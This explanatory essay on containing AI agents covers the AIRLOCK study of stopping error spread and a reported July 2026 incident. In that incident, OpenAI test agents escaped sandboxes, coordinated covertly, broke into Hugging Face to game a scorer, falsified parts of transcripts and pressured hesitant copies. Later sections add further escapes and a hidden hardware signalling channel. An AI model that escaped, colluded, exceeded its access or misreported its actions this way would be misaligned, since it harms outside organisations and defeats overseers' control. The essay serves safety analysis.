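When several agents work together, one can act on another's mistake before anyone notices. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a smart-home service. A planning agent gave an assistant a device schedule with a wrong entry. The assistant used the schedule to answer users and switch a lamp on and off, and its memory carried the error from one request to the next. A separate automation agent controlled other devices without using the schedule.

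In one test, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then the error had typically reached 15 of 81 tasks, and the assistant had sent seven faulty lamp commands. Another 13 would follow if nobody intervened, the first after about 7.6 seconds. Almost none of these later commands existed yet, so cancelling queued commands would not have helped.

The table shows what happened after the alert under different responses.

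| Response | Faulty lamp commands | Answers affected by the error | Commands from the separate automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's and assistant's work | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock: pause everything the error reached | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock: withdraw only the lamp permission | 0 | About 33 | 10 |

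Blocking the schedule came too late because the assistant had already read it. Airlock records which agent has read what, uses that record to trace where the error spread, and then pauses the affected agents or withdraws particular permissions. To choose which permissions to withdraw, it looks for the least disruptive set that cuts every route from the error to a protected action.

In this test, Airlock's full pause did no better than stopping the assistant. The narrower response kept the assistant running, but the error affected every answer it gave. Zhan and colleagues had classed answers as unprotected, so how much damage they prevented depended on that choice as well as on the software. Airlock helped more in other tests, where it kept 68 to 96 percentage points more unaffected work going than other methods that stopped all the faulty actions.

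A stop command also takes time to work, just as Starship did not break up immediately after its abort charges fired. Airlock normally allows 400 milliseconds for a command to take effect and another 50 for planning. If a faulty action is due in 300 milliseconds, Airlock rules out any switch with that delay and searches for another. At the busiest site, however, 1 per cent of commands took about 2.3 seconds or longer. Airlock therefore blocks a wider area first and loosens the restrictions only after every site has confirmed the change.

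The harm an agent does before a stop takes effect is roughly its rate of action multiplied by the delay. The assistant operated the lamp about once every seven seconds, so a delay of 2.3 seconds would usually let through no more than one command. A trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second would send 2,300 in that time.

Airlock also depends on an alert that correctly identifies the original error, and on every action passing through its controls. Zhan and colleagues don't claim that it can contain agents that adapt to evade it. Airlock can't undo actions taken before the alert, such as the seven lamp commands. If an agent deletes a database with a single request, as happened at PocketOS, a later stop command may not prevent any of the damage.

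## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: agents that crossed their boundary

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the environment it had built for them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most attempts to measure an agent's blast radius start from a list of what the agent can reach, but nobody would have listed Hugging Face's servers, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet.

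### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, in each of which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wanted to see what its models could do, so it left out many of the safeguards it applies to its products. Each agent had its own sandbox and could use a shared internal service to install software. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model similar in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

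Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them left a request for help where others could find it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

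The three investigators came from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research and spent six days at OpenAI. The company gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts and did not pay them. It could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that they disclosed any important removal. They did not check OpenAI's own account or study what happened after 13 July.

On 11 July the agents began running their own programs on Hugging Face's servers. They gained administrator-level control of several clusters (groups of linked computers) and collected credentials for databases, code and cloud accounts. OpenAI's agents also entered four other outside services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

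Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face hoping to find clues about the test's automatic scorer. Early reports, such as Fortune (2026), had described them as looking for the test's answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each string. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

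Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own network, and staff connected the two events on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Their staff closed the faults they knew about, rebuilt the shared service and let the tests resume, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

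### An incomplete list of permitted actions

The test was designed to let each agent run code in its sandbox, install software and submit an answer. An engineer estimating the agents' blast radius from that design would have expected, at worst, a ruined sandbox and a false test score.

| | What OpenAI intended | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents | No contact | About 1,200 exchanged messages and files |
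| The internet | No access | Searched it and entered outside services |
| OpenAI's own systems | A sandbox and a service for installing software | Gained administrator access to a research cluster |
| The record of their actions | No changes | Falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators evaluated |

The routes out were already within the agents' blast radius, since permitted actions include those nobody intended, and the engineer's list would have been incomplete. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. A worst case worked out from known routes is therefore a minimum, and the true worst case may be far more severe.

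These agents spent days looking for routes and found new ones after OpenAI had closed the old ones, whereas chlorine leaks through any hole but doesn't search for one. Human intruders also search, so security engineers have long had to plan for it. The new problem is that the owner unintentionally starts the search, thousands of times over, inside its own network.

The list also depends on the model. A weaker model in the same sandbox might never have found a way out. Upgrading the model can therefore enlarge an agent's blast radius even if its permissions stay the same, much as reactors outgrew their containment buildings.

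People outside the company that runs an agent can't easily tell whether the agent could reach them. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* argues that Hugging Face was broken into because it looked like a useful shortcut. Any organisation that might hold something helpful to an agent's task could be in the same position, even if it has no dealings with the agent's owner.

Long before companies had AI agents, researchers debated whether anyone could confine a capable AI. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions. They discussed physical isolation, but worried that the AI might talk its guards into letting it out. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. OpenAI's agents had much more freedom than an oracle, since they could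 run code and use a shared service. They got out without having to persuade any person, though they did persuade one another.

### Copies that act together

One agent hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its instructions didn't cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of requiring two keys assumes that the people or programs holding them are independent, so a second agent with the same goal adds very little protection.

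Copies of a model share its weaknesses, just as every computer running a faulty program shares the fault. But the agents at OpenAI could also build on one another's discoveries. Suppose that getting out of a sandbox takes three separate discoveries, and that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making any one of them. The chance that somebody gets out is then:

- 1,200 agents working alone: 1,200 × (1/1,000)³ = about 1 in 830,000
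- 1,200 agents sharing what they find: (1 − 0.999^1,200)³ = about 34 per cent

These numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that the agents' discoveries are independent, but copies of one model will often find and miss the same things. Still, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time to work. Testing one agent in a sandbox is therefore poor evidence of what a thousand agents could do if they can find each other.

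Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the other agents. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some of the agents it used as recruiters pressured others that had little time left. An owner who expected each agent to protect its own score would not have predicted this behavior.

Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in, so a refusal by any one copy did little to protect the victim. Some agents read the messages, called the attack unethical and left, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

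### Why disclosure can't be undone

Hugging Face could cancel the stolen credentials and rebuild its servers, but it could not take back information that had already leaked. OpenAI reports that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, where anyone could have downloaded it. If such data includes a test's answers, later models may learn them from the web, making the test a poor measure of their ability.

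The known damage was small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, has said that no critical data was stolen, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. But the agents held credentials that gave them access to much more. The harm seems to have stayed small mainly because they were focused on a test, and an agent with a different task might have copied something else.

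Fallout from a reactor can't be called back either, but it thins out as it spreads and its radioactivity decays. A copied file stays complete however many times it is copied, so moving people further away doesn't protect them as it does from explosives and chlorine. Some information loses its value, as a password does once its owner changes it, but a medical record doesn't. California alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's agents also accessed foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports.

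### Was the test a special case?

OpenAI had told these agents to break into software, given some of them impossible tasks and removed many of their usual safeguards, a combination few customers would use. The company later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and harness it uses for ChatGPT, and found that this setup could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also monitors the reasoning its models write down before they act, but it did not do so in the July tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

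This is a good reason not to expect 700 ChatGPT sessions to attack a company together. But OpenAI measured the hundredfold drop itself, and the drop is in how often agents misbehave. If 1 in 100 unprotected runs attacked infrastructure, a hundredfold drop would still leave 100 attacks per million runs. The real number should be far lower, because ordinary tasks give an agent much less reason to attack anything, but nobody has shown that it is zero.

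Other episodes make the July test look less exceptional. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that a limited group inside the company was using for its work. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access until it had added monitoring. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, a model got out of its environment during a training run. Developers have to run tests like ExploitGym to find out how dangerous a model is, so these tests need limits that hold when the usual safeguards are off.

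### Other unauthorised access in 2026

Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* names Google among the companies whose AI has reportedly misbehaved. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst incidents.

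The full number of incidents is unknown. By 1 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for more cases, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI considered the Hugging Face break-in the most severe case it had found. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public. Losing control doesn't always mean a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

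### Pauses and stronger boundaries

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It now monitors the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. Unlike Knight Capital's technicians, OpenAI's staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe kind of alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

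The escape on 20 September, in which the model reached an outside chatbot, was an early test of these changes. California alleges that OpenAI detected it within minutes but the run continued another two hours before human reviewers intervened. That would be four times the 30-minute limit, although OpenAI may not have classed this alert among the most severe. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models until 1 October.

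OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month after internal tests, according to reports relayed by IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in those tests. Withholding a model protects the public from customers' use of it, but would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the July attack.

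The company needs better boundaries against that danger, and the July failure is arguably the best case for building them. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Agents use an "offline world" of saved web pages and can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. This resembles Kletz's advice to hold less of a dangerous substance, since an agent can't misuse a connection it doesn't have. But this only works if the connection is actually absent. The model that escaped on 20 September was already in the offline world and got out because of a configuration mistake.

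Before restarting training, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to look for weaknesses. The agents found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them, and a hidden way to signal to one another through shared hardware. According to Engadget, OpenAI fixed flaws in several virtual machines and added monitoring checks for agents trying to collaborate. The company said the agents had found no way onto the internet that they could "easily exploit" without its monitors noticing, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). This doesn't rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones where stopping the agent depends on a monitor raising the alarm and someone acting in time. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier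 AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

A model trained in isolation, with only saved pages to practise on, may also handle the live web badly. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* reports that Anthropic doubts developers can faithfully simulate complex web research offline. OpenAI plans to keep training offline until its other safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what improvements that would take.
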